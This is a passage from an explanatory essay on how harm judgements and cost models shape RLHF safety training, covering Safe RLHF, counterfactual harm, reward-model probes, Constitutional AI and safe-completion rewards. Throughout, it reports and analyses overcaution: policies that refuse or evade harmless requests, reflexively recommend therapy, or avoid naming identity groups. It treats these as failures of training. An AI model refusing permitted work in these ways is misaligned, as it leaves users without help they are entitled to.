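The experiments are harder to dismiss. Pandit and colleagues took the Safe RLHF model's responses to 1,000 prompts and scored them with two cost models. The Safe RLHF cost model counted 94 responses as safe, and experts agreed on 86 of those. Pandit and colleagues' own model counted 786 as safe, and experts agreed on 714. The Safe RLHF cost model must therefore have counted as unsafe at least 628 responses that the experts considered safe. One example they give is advice to a novelist to call a locksmith, because you can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick.

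Pandit and colleagues blame this on sensitivity to alarming words. But the cost model might instead rank these responses sensibly and have its zero in the wrong place for them, and a count at a single threshold can't distinguish the two explanations. Dai and colleagues' cost models were right about safety at least 84% of the time on their own test data, so something changed between the two settings. If the problem is mainly a misplaced zero, a few hundred new safety labels would fix it without retraining the ranking.

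To fix this, Pandit and colleagues drop the rankings and train a classifier on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. In 1,172 comparisons, people found the resulting policy's answer less harmful 677 times and the Safe RLHF policy's 455 times, with 40 ties. This seems to contradict the earlier ablation, in which a classifier did worse. But they also changed how the policy is penalised, and they leave separating the two effects to future work.

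### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

Dai and colleagues first wrote their limit as a condition on every response, then relaxed it to a condition on the average, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every response. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out that safe answers can then offset unsafe ones, which they call safety compensation. If a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of +5, its average cost is −2.5, which satisfies the limit of zero even though half its answers are unsafe.

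Lowering the limit to −3 would catch this case, but not one with costs of −12 and +5, which average −3.5. Apart from a small penalty on large scores, the loss also doesn't limit how negative the cost of a very safe response can be, so a few emphatic refusals can lower the average a lot. A low average cost therefore can't show how many responses are above zero.

Peng and colleagues replace each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. A safe response at −10 then counts as 0 and an unsafe one at 5 still counts as 5, so the average is 2.5, which exceeds the limit. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below zero even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the ordinary average did not make the model safer, but training with the new rule reduced the number of unsafe responses.

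Pandit and colleagues also take a maximum with zero, but their training objective does so after averaging. In the example, max(−2.5, 0) is 0, so there is no penalty. They acknowledge that their rule enforces safety only in expectation, and argue that a limit on each response would make training brittle.

The stricter rule depends more on an accurate zero point. Giving a response a cost of +0.2 instead of −0.2 hardly changes an average, but under the rule of Peng and colleagues it determines whether the response is penalized at all. If one response in seven is on the wrong side of zero, the policy will avoid some harmless answers and give some harmful ones without any penalty. The gain in their experiments was also measured by the cost model, so it is only as reliable as that model's boundary between harmful and harmless responses.

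### Deciding whether to release a model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use the zero point to decide whether to accept a trained policy. Their method tests the policy on held-out prompts and calculates an upper bound on its average cost that should hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the bound is at or below zero, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the original model.

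Suppose a policy has an average cost of −0.4 on 400 test prompts, with a standard deviation of 4. The 95% bound is −0.4 + 1.65 × 4/√400, or −0.07, so the policy passes. Adding 0.1 to every cost changes no comparison, but it raises the bound to +0.03, so the same policy fails.

Chittepu and colleagues drop the safety labels from the cost model's loss and train it on rankings alone. They describe the label terms as artificially inflating the costs of harmful responses and deflating those of harmless ones. But Dai and colleagues used those terms to make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless. With rankings alone, two cost models that differ by a constant fit the data equally well, and one may approve a policy that the other rejects. The statistical guarantee holds for the average of the cost model's scores, but it cannot be a guarantee about harm until someone recentres those scores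 using responses that people have judged acceptable or unacceptable.

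## Good as the absence of harm: what harm judgements leave open

If all the data are judgements of harm, the developer doesn't know how to rank harmless responses, even if the learned reward has the correct sign, few of its labels are wrong, and its zero lies on the border between harmful and harmless responses. A refusal and an excellent answer can be equally harmless, but most users would much rather have the answer.

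Two claims about harm are easy to confuse here:

- *Less harmful is better.* If two responses are alike in every other way, the less harmful one is better.
- *Nothing is good except less harm.* If two responses are equally harmful, neither is better than the other.

The scoring rules −2·harm + substance, −2·harm, and −2·harm − substance all satisfy the first claim, because more harm lowers the score under each. Only −2·harm satisfies the second, because it ignores substance. When a red-team worker marks a robbery plan as more harmful than a refusal, the developer learns which response does less harm. Together with the assumption that harm is bad, this supports the first claim. It is not evidence for the second, because nobody asked the worker whether information or kindness is worth anything when no harm is at stake.

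### When harm and substance always occur together

A constructed example shows how a reward model can learn the wrong reward from correct labels. The true reward is −2·harm + 1·substance. Every comparison in the data pairs a harmful answer (harm 1, substance 1) with a refusal (harm 0, substance 0), and people pick the response they think is better overall. The harmful answer scores −1 and the refusal scores 0, so 73% of people pick the refusal.

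A reward model with weight a on harm and weight b on substance gives the harmful answer a score of a + b. It predicts the 73% correctly whenever a + b = −1, so the data fix only the sum of the two weights. The table lists some pairs of weights that fit equally well. Its last column gives the predicted share of people who prefer a substantive answer to a refusal when the request is harmless.

| Weight on harm | Weight on substance | Refusal beats harmful answer | Harmless request: answer beats refusal |
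|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (true) | +1 (true) | 73% | 73% |
| −1 | 0 | 73% | 50% |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0 | −1 | 73% | 27% |
| +1 | −2 | 73% | 12% |

The second row represents the claim that only less harm is good. The objective in the last row rewards harm but still fits every comparison because it penalises substance so heavily.

Because the rows fit the data equally well, the training procedure determines which one is learned. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to how much the two responses differ on that feature. The responses here differ by 1 on both features, so both weights always change by the same amount. If both start at zero, they end at −0.5 each. Of all the weights that fit, these also have the smallest sum of squares, so a penalty on large weights would favour them too.

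The learned reward correctly penalizes harm, but it also penalizes substance, which it should reward. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, and a refusal and an answer that start out equally likely, the optimal policy would refuse a harmless request about 22,000 times as often as it answered.

A real reward model starts from a language model, which may already favour substance. In this example, training preserves the difference b − a between the substance and harm weights. If the weights start at 0 on harm and 2 on substance, they end at −1.5 and +0.5, so substance keeps the right sign. If they start at 0 and 0.5, they end at −0.75 and −0.25, and substance gets the wrong sign. The sign of the learned substance weight therefore depends on the starting weights, which the annotators never judged.

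There is evidence that reward models keep traces of their starting point. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Early in training, those built on Llama favoured words about agency, and those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, or closeness to others. The difference shrank as training went on, and more preference data reduced the inherited bias. In the constructed example, more data of the same kind would not help, because no comparison separates harm from substance.

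Adding a different comparison does help. If people also compare a safe substantive answer with a refusal, 73% pick the answer, so b = 1 and a = −2. Getting the sign right doesn't take many such pairs. Twenty of them, added to any number of the original kind, would give an estimate of 1 for the weight on substance, with a standard error of about 0.5.

Comparing the harmful answer with the safe substantive one would also work, as long as people judge which is better overall. Because both answers have the same substance, the 88% preference for the safe one gives a = −2, and b = 1 follows from the sum.

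The remedy fails if people report only which response is more harmful. Suppose their judgements follow −2·harm exactly. Comparing the two substantive answers again gives a = −2, but the harmful answer now scores two points below the refusal rather than one, so b = 0. With varied data, the reward model learns that substance has no effect on harm, which is correct. A developer who uses this model as the whole objective has adopted the second claim without asking anyone about it.

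Harm judgements therefore leave two separate gaps. Varied comparisons can distinguish harm from whatever usually accompanies it, but finding out what else people value requires asking them. Anthropic did this by collecting separate data on helpfulness, and Bai and colleagues report that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other.

### Harm compared with what?

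Philosophers have struggled to define harm, but on the most widely accepted definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Under this definition, the answer to "Which response is more harmful?" depends on what would have happened without each response, as well as on the responses themselves.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. They choose a default action and compare the person's utility, a number for how well off she is, with what it would have been under the default. When the outcomes are certain,

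harm = max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

benefit = max(0, U(actual) − U(default))

When outcomes are uncertain, this definition of harm averages over what would have happened, but it doesn't specify the default against which harm is judged. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, she does him no harm, because by default people keep their clubs. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him. The action and Bob's utilities are the same in both cases, but the default differs.

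Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, make the same point with a customer who leaves no tip. This harms the waiter in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. If we change their example so that the customer leaves $4, the sign depends on the default. The waiter is $6 worse off than the default if he could count on $10, and $4 better off if he expected nothing.

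In the constructed example, the harmful answer has a true score of −1, the refusal 0 and the safe substantive answer +1. The table uses these scores as the user's utility and lists the harm each response does under two defaults.

| Default | Harmful answer | Refusal | Safe substantive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe substantive answer | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the default is a refusal, the refusal and the safe answer tie because neither is worse than the default. If the default is a good answer, refusing counts as harm, and ranking the responses from least to most harmful gives the true order. In general, minimising harm against a default with utility d is the same as maximising min(U, d), where U is the response's utility, so improvements beyond the default don't count.

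Judgements of harm are most useful for learning what is good when the default, the response against which harm is measured, is high enough that "less harmful" and "better" nearly coincide. But setting such a default requires knowing what a good response would be, and the annotators must have that default in mind. Bai and colleagues let their workers interpret harm as they saw fit, so two workers could use different defaults and both be right. A worker comparing a robbery plan with a refusal also has little reason to compare either with a better answer that isn't on the screen.

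Beckers and colleagues define harm using a default utility instead of a default action. An event can harm someone only if it leaves them below that level and causes the worse outcome in place of a better one. They object that under the definition of Richens and colleagues, the default action can never do harm. For example, a doctor might follow the guidelines and prescribe a drug that sets off a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, that definition assigns zero harm to the prescription.

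For that question, Richens and colleagues would choose no treatment as the default, which makes the harm positive. They also offer counterexamples of their own. In one, Alice steals Bob's only dollar and Eve, out of pity, gives him another. Bob ends up with a dollar, so if the default utility is that of having one dollar, Alice's theft did him no harm. Richens and colleagues can separate the direct effect of the theft from Eve's gift, but they must then also choose which consequences to include.

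Neither paper gives a general method for choosing the default, and both treat the freedom to choose it as an advantage. Richens and colleagues compare the question of harm to the question of whether a drug is effective, which can't be answered until someone specifies the alternative. That seems right, but it makes a harm label without a stated default incomplete in the same way as a click recorded without its instruction.

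Harm judgements also depend on which alternatives are considered. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car comes upon a stationary car and steers into the safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob, less than doing nothing would have. The manufacturer argues that the car chose the better of its two options. Bob replies that it should have alerted him, because he could have swerved and escaped unhurt. The formal analysis shows that they disagree about which options to count, but not who is right. Preference data have the same limitation, since the less harmful of two responses may still be much worse than a third that nobody wrote.

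### A policy that does nothing

A system that only minimises harm can simply take the default action, because that action has zero harm by definition and no action can have less.

Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With no treatment as the default, their theorem that benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility gives the last column:

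| Option | Survival | Harm: dies, but would have lived untreated | Benefit: lives, but would have died untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 40% |

According to Richens and colleagues, doctors favour treatment 1 over treatment 2 because it never kills a patient who would have recovered. The harm column shows this difference, which survival rates miss. But a doctor who looked only at the harm column would be indifferent between treatment 1 and sending everyone home, although treatment 1 saves 30 patients in every hundred. If treatment 1 had even a tiny risk of killing someone who would otherwise have lived, this doctor would send everyone home.

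If the default is treatment 1, for instance because clinical guidelines require it, withholding treatment does harm in 30% of cases. The doctor now has a reason to treat, but no reason to look for anything better than treatment 1. Richens and colleagues similarly distinguish a doctor who neglects a duty to treat from a bystander with no such duty. They count the bystander's inaction as zero harm, but add that failing to benefit someone may also be morally reprehensible.

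For a chat model, refusing is the equivalent of sending patients home. Suppose a substantive answer to an ordinary question has a 1% chance of causing harm. Its true reward in the constructed example is −0.02 + 1 = 0.98, well above that of a refusal, but its reward under −2·harm alone is −0.02, slightly below that of a refusal. If the initial policy was equally likely to answer or refuse, and the KL penalty is as weak as Anthropic's, even this small gap is enough to make the optimal policy refuse almost every time.

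None of this is an argument against penalising harm. Richens and colleagues recommend maximising utility minus λ times harm, where λ sets how averse to harm the system is. They tried this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data, with a dose of zero as the default. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day when harm was ignored and 17.3 mg when λ was 100. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement in symptoms by only 2%. Minimising harm alone would have given a dose of zero.

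They also prove a result that applies to reward models. In their terms, an action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The result covers any objective that scores only the situation, the action and the outcome, including one learned from human feedback. Under mild conditions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make optimising that objective select a strictly harmful action. For example, feedback might teach a medical system to count deaths after treatment 2 as worse than deaths after treatment 1, but no fixed extra penalty is right for every population of patients. The theorem shows that such a change exists, not that it is likely, and its definition of harm again depends on a chosen default.

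### A world with nobody left to harm

Moral philosophers had this argument long before reward models existed. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Karl Popper proposed replacing the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He thought ethical demands are clearer when stated negatively.

R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied with a thought experiment. A ruler controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it, the people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die. A ruler whose only principle is to reduce suffering therefore has a duty to use it. Smart considered this plainly wicked, and pointed out that an ordinary utilitarian can explain why, because the weapon also destroys all the happiness those people would have had.

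If a hundred people will each have 10 units of enjoyment and 3 of suffering, their total suffering is 300 and their balance of enjoyment over suffering is +700. In the empty world, both totals are zero. The empty world has the worse balance but the least possible suffering, so judged by suffering alone, no improvement to the hundred people's lives could make their world better than the empty one.

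Toby Ord explains in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that Popper offered the principle as one of three practical principles for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. J. J. C. Smart, in an essay also called *Negative utilitarianism*, argues that a charitable reader should not take Popper to be a negative utilitarian in the sense used by Smart's brother.

R. N. Smart had anticipated part of this reply. He granted that a ruler who blows up the world could count as a tyrant, but he thought the case against tyranny rests largely on the misery it causes in the long run, and there would be no long run if the world were destroyed. So the objection seems fair against a principle that stands alone, but much weaker against Popper's own position. Similarly, in reward models, a harm score is far less dangerous as one term in an objective than as the whole objective.

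Under the counterfactual definition of harm, the weapon in the thought experiment is harmful, but only because the utilities include enjoyment. If the default is to leave people alone and death has a utility of zero, the weapon takes 7 units of utility from each of the hundred people, for a total harm of 700 units. Anyone who condemns the weapon in this way has already accepted that something besides less suffering is good.

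Smart conceded one advantage of the negative principle, that people agree more readily on evils than on goods. This is a good reason to collect harm judgements, even though they can't provide the whole objective. But the claim is empirical, and agreement about evils has limits, as one annotator's conflicting ratings of the two reactor requests show.

### Do reward models treat good and bad as opposites?

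If good were simply the absence of bad, a reward model's ranking of answers to "what is the best thing?" should be the reverse of its ranking for "what is the worst thing?" Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" and to the same question with "worst". The vocabulary was about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

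In the two rankings, some tokens scored well on one question and badly on the other, as the simple view predicts, but many scored badly on both. A few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", an invented word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

This is less surprising if a score has two parts. Let q be how suitable a token is as an answer to either question and v how positive its meaning is. The score is then roughly q + v for "best" and q − v for "worst", so the rankings would be exact opposites only if every token had the same q. A fragment of computer code has a low q and scores low on both, while "depends" has a high q and a v near zero. Adding a token's two scores isolates q and subtracting them isolates v, and Christian and colleagues sorted the tokens in both ways.

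A sound reward model should therefore fail the mirror test, since a code fragment is a poor answer to either question. This makes a low score ambiguous. For a similar question about the "greatest" thing, the lowest-scoring tokens of one small Gemma-based model were mostly slurs and words for violence, while those of a Llama-based model from the same developer were mostly code fragments. Neither list should be read as a ranking of evils.

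The reward models were also more sensitive to differences among good answers than among bad ones. Christian and colleagues took lists of words that experts had rated from negative to positive and measured how steeply the models' scores rose with the rating. For "best", the slope was steeper among positive words in nine of the ten models. For "worst", it was steeper among negative words on average, but only five models showed this individually.

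People show a similar effect. Christian and colleagues cite research in which people chose between an exciting holiday with many attractions and many drawbacks and an ordinary one with few of either. People tended to pick the exciting holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. The invented example of the informative but dangerous response shows the same pattern.

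Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators for the better response may leave reward models less able to distinguish degrees of bad. That is plausible, but they didn't compare a model trained on "better" judgements with one trained on "worse" judgements, so they can't tell whether the question is the cause.

They also compared the models with a website where 12,515 users had chosen 1.8 million times which of two things, people or concepts they ranked higher. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It averaged 0.29 over all items, 0.19 among the hundred that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the hundred they ranked lowest. Most models placed the Holocaust, which people ranked last, considerably higher. For two unrelated rankings of a hundred items, τ typically differs from zero by about 0.07, so the models' order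 at the bottom hardly matched people's. But the gap between 0.19 and 0.08 is too small to be strong evidence that the models match people less closely at the bottom than at the top.

The results for groups of people are more worrying. The website's users ranked "Black people" at about 200 out of some 7,500 items, while the average model rank was about 6,600. "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring short answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. If the model had learned that a group was bad, naming it should have scored well as an answer to "worst". A low score on both looks more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all.

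Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training is responsible, because identity terms appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected responses. The constructed example shows how that could happen. If a group's name and an insult always appear together in the worse response, the comparisons determine only the sum of their weights, and a model that starts from zero divides the penalty equally between them. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the training data are poorly documented, which makes it hard to trace a model's behaviour to its source. If it is correct, the data need to include comparisons in which people prefer a response that mentions the group harmlessly.

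## What training on harm judgements produced

Anthropic ran into this problem in practice while training its assistant in 2022. Bai and colleagues report that, early in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For instance, they recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This greatly limited how useful the models were.

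The reward model for these policies was trained on both helpfulness comparisons and harm judgements, and the policies were trained on ordinary requests as well as red-team prompts. But on red-team prompts, the inverted harm labels were almost the only information about which responses were good.

### Why refusing scored so well

The researchers compared the policy's scores during training with the scores of responses in the comparison data. On red-team prompts, the policy's average reached the upper tail of the range for the harm data. On helpfulness prompts, it stayed well inside the range. They concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and expected such a model to be very hard to provoke but not very helpful.

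Bai and colleagues think that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a red-team prompt. A model then only has to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than learning to help with all the others. Another experiment in the paper supports this. The researchers built a detector from a language model's internal activity on ordinary requests and showed it just ten harmful prompts. Given a red-team prompt and an ordinary request, it scored the red-team prompt as more suspicious about 94% of the time. A version built on a model with only 13 million parameters reached 86%. The test was easy, though, because the ordinary requests were not chosen to sound alarming.

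Collecting more harm comparisons of the same kind would not have helped much. If a refusal is the least harmful response possible, a model that has learned to refuse has nothing left to improve. And because each red-team conversation continued from the more harmful response, the later turns never included an example of a sophisticated reply. Bai and colleagues conclude that models could learn only what not to do from their dataset.

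The final collection also included few harm comparisons from improved systems. These systems supplied 74,000 of about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, and their better responses taught the reward model to tell good from very good. They supplied only 2,000 of about 44,000 harm comparisons. The remaining harm comparisons showed workers two responses from the project's earliest model, which rarely responded wisely to people with harmful plans, such as robbing a bank.

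The developers partly solved the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, but this doesn't change how the reward model ranks responses to harmful requests. As a fuller solution, they proposed asking workers to choose the best possible response to a harmful request, so that workers could prefer a "hostage negotiator" response to a refusal.

### Reward models that had seen only one kind of judgement

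Bai and colleagues also measured how much the two kinds of data conflict. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harm comparisons from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. The models trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other kind.

A reward model that had learned nothing relevant would get about half the pairs right. To do much worse, a model has to systematically prefer the responses people rejected, which happens when a feature weight has the wrong sign. In the constructed example with harm and substance, the reward model that learned a weight of −0.5 for each prefers a refusal to a good answer even when the request is harmless.

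The experiment does not prove that this mechanism was at work. The model trained only on helpfulness may have had no wrong weight. If it had learned to reward substance and ignore harm, it would score the robbery plan higher than the refusal because the plan does more of what the user asked, and it would therefore fail the harm test.

The harm-only model's failure is harder to explain without something like a wrong sign on some property of the responses, but that property may not be substance. The model may have learned to favour apologies, short replies or the absence of certain words. It was also scoring responses about recipes and history after training on conversations about crime and abuse. Finding the cause would require pairs of responses to harmless requests that differ in one property at a time, but the mixing experiment compared whole datasets.

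Reward models trained on a mixture learned both kinds of judgement, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When the researchers changed the weighting from equal to ten to one in favour of harm comparisons, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest (52 billion parameters). They suggest that a mixed reward model may first classify the conversation and then score the response by the standard for that class. If so, a substantive answer could raise the score in one class and lower it in the other, and a misclassified request would be scored by the wrong standard. A person complaining about a bad day would then receive the reply meant for a red-teamer. This explanation would fit the therapy recommendations, but nobody tested it.

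### What the preferred responses were like

Anthropic later published the comparisons, and many developers trained models on them. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations listed as preferred in the harm portion. They classified each conversation by how the model behaved in it, without considering the rejected conversation it was paired with.

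| Preferred response | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition, or failure to understand the request | 44.5% |
| Harmful: complies with the request or voices harmful opinions | 43.7% |

All of these labels can be correct, because each one records only that the other response was worse. But fewer than one in eight of the preferred responses is something a developer would want a model to write. The researchers sorted the responses themselves, with one reader per conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the sorting would have to be very wrong for most of the preferred responses to be acceptable.

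Chehbouni and colleagues then tested what models learn from the dataset. They used three small, older language models with little safety training, so any caution would come from the new data. They trained each model by DPO, once on the helpfulness comparisons alone and once on the full dataset. They then evaluated the models on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts used to check whether a model refuses safe requests as well as unsafe ones.

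| Model | Safe prompts refused: helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused: full dataset | Unsafe prompts refused: helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused: full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 34% | 0.1% | 61% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16% | 1.4% | 44% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26% | 1.0% | 63% |

Training on the harm comparisons made the models refuse more unsafe requests, but also many more safe ones. GPT-2 refused about 61 more of every hundred unsafe prompts and about 34 more of every hundred safe ones.

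Some of these refusals were expressions of confusion rather than signs of caution. The researchers counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and after training on the full dataset the models often apologised for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs, up from 0.1%. Workers had preferred confused replies to toxic ones, and the models seem to have learned to sound confused. The percentages come from three weak models trained on one dataset, so they can't be used to estimate how often current chat models refuse harmless requests.

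The audit also provides evidence on whether harmlessness training teaches models to avoid naming certain groups. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more frequent in the harm portion, while "young" and "old" are more frequent in the helpfulness portion. Chehbouni and colleagues wrote 2,500 prompts by inserting 50 identity terms into questions about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, compared with 30% of those using "young" and 20% of those using "older".

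The researchers then removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms and trained the models again. On XSTest, refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia. The drops are some evidence that training had attached a penalty to the terms themselves. But GPT-2's refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%, so part of the change may come from weaker safety training overall. Removing an equal number of harm comparisons at random would have helped separate the two effects.

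Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite Anthropic's work. Half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers object that this literature treats the trade-off as a consequence of making models safe, when oversimplified objectives or poor data may be responsible. The objection is fair for a safe question about a minority, because a good answer harms nobody. But the two goals do conflict for the robbery plan, because the response that most fully serves the request is also the dangerous one.

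### Asking for an explanation instead of an evasion

Anthropic's next attempt, later in 2022, aimed for an assistant that is never evasive. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) attribute the old assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. They say that asking them to choose the more harmful response may also have contributed. After one objectionable request, the old assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

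In the new method, a helpful model answered a red-team prompt, criticised its answer under one of 16 written principles, and then rewrote it. When asked for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app, then revised its answer to explain that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The developers trained a fresh model to imitate such revisions, so it already tended to write substantive, safe answers before reinforcement learning started.

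For that next stage, a language model compared pairs of responses to harmful prompts. Its 182,831 judgements replaced the human harm labels, while people still provided the helpfulness labels. Under one instruction, the model had to pick the less harmful response, and an added sentence directed it to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Because the added sentence describes good behaviour, it can favour a thoughtful answer over a curt refusal when both are harmless.

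Anthropic reports that the resulting model was "virtually never evasive", and workers also judged it more harmless than models trained on human harm labels. But besides changing the training, the company had also changed the test, by instructing workers to prefer a response that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were similarly harmless.

Under these instructions, the harmlessness score of an assistant trained by the old method fell in the later stages of training. The researchers suspect that the assistant was becoming more and more evasive. Its reward model, which had learned from answers to the old question, probably rewarded evasiveness, but evasiveness lowered the score in the evaluation because the developers had asked people a different question.

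Over-training on a description of good behaviour can still produce exaggerated replies. Some models became harsh towards the user, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to red-team prompts. The developers reduced this by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and by using all 16 when labelling.

The developers also limited how confident the labels could be. When the judging model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%, so they restricted them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of only 0.41, whereas training on a label close to 100% keeps pushing the scores apart. They judged these remedies partly by reading samples, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

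### Safe completions

OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5. The company had trained its earlier models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example of this going wrong. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one phrased as an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more like a plan.

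In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the reward depends on the response instead. One score, s, runs from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's rules to 1 for full compliance. Another, h, runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s

Safer alternatives count towards h too. With invented scores, four responses to the bank-robbery request might earn the following rewards:

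| Response | Safety s | Helpfulness h | Reward h · s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Substantive safe answer | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Answer with a minor violation | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The refusal and the safe answer would get the same score on safety alone, but multiplying safety (s) by helpfulness (h) gives them different rewards. If s stays the same, an increase in h changes the reward by s times that increase. Since s is never negative, the reward can't put a negative weight on helpfulness, provided that h really measures it.

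The formula also has weak points. If the bare refusal had no helpfulness, it would earn zero, the same as the full plan. The refusal therefore ranks higher only if it gets some credit for helpfulness, which OpenAI's helpfulness score is meant to give when a refusal is clear and well reasoned. As the last row shows, a minor violation can also raise the reward if it makes the answer much more helpful. OpenAI describes the goal as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to its safety rules, but how strict this reward is depends on how much small violations lower the safety score.

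OpenAI tested the approach on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on sensitive topics. In one comparison between two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on the rest. On a four-point helpfulness scale, it scored more than one point higher than the other model on malicious requests, but only slightly higher on harmless and ambiguous ones.

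The large gain comes partly from the scoring scale, which gives 1 point for a bare refusal and 2 for safety advice. A model that adds advice to its refusals therefore gains a point even if it withholds the same information. The small gain on harmless requests suggests that, in this comparison, the method mainly improved replies to requests the model shouldn't fully answer.

Human reviewers provide a check that doesn't rely on that scale or on OpenAI's rules. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model wrote each one, and judged safety by their own standards. The helpfulness column leaves out ties.

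| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence about the method than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models differ in many other ways. In the controlled pair, reviewers judged the safe-completion model the more helpful one far more often, with no loss of safety. Clearly unsafe responses were also a third less common. OpenAI ran all of these evaluations on its own models, so independent replication would be valuable.

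Developers can also improve the content of refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* does this by steering refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### When penalties alone are enough

Research on mathematical reasoning seems to contradict the idea that a model needs to see what is good. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 7,500 problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. One version of the training worked only by making correct solutions more likely, and another only by making wrong solutions less likely. The researchers then tested each model on new problems from the same collection.

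| Training | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with PPO (a standard algorithm) | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Only penalising wrong solutions did nearly as well on a single attempt as also rewarding correct ones. It kept the model's solutions varied, whereas only rewarding correct solutions made the model use fewer approaches and solve fewer problems within 256 attempts.

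To see where the improvement comes from, consider a single word of a solution. Before choosing a word, a language model gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the model picks a word with probability p and the solution turns out to be wrong, the penalty changes the logits in these proportions:

- for the chosen word, −p(1 − p)
- for any other word with probability q, +pq

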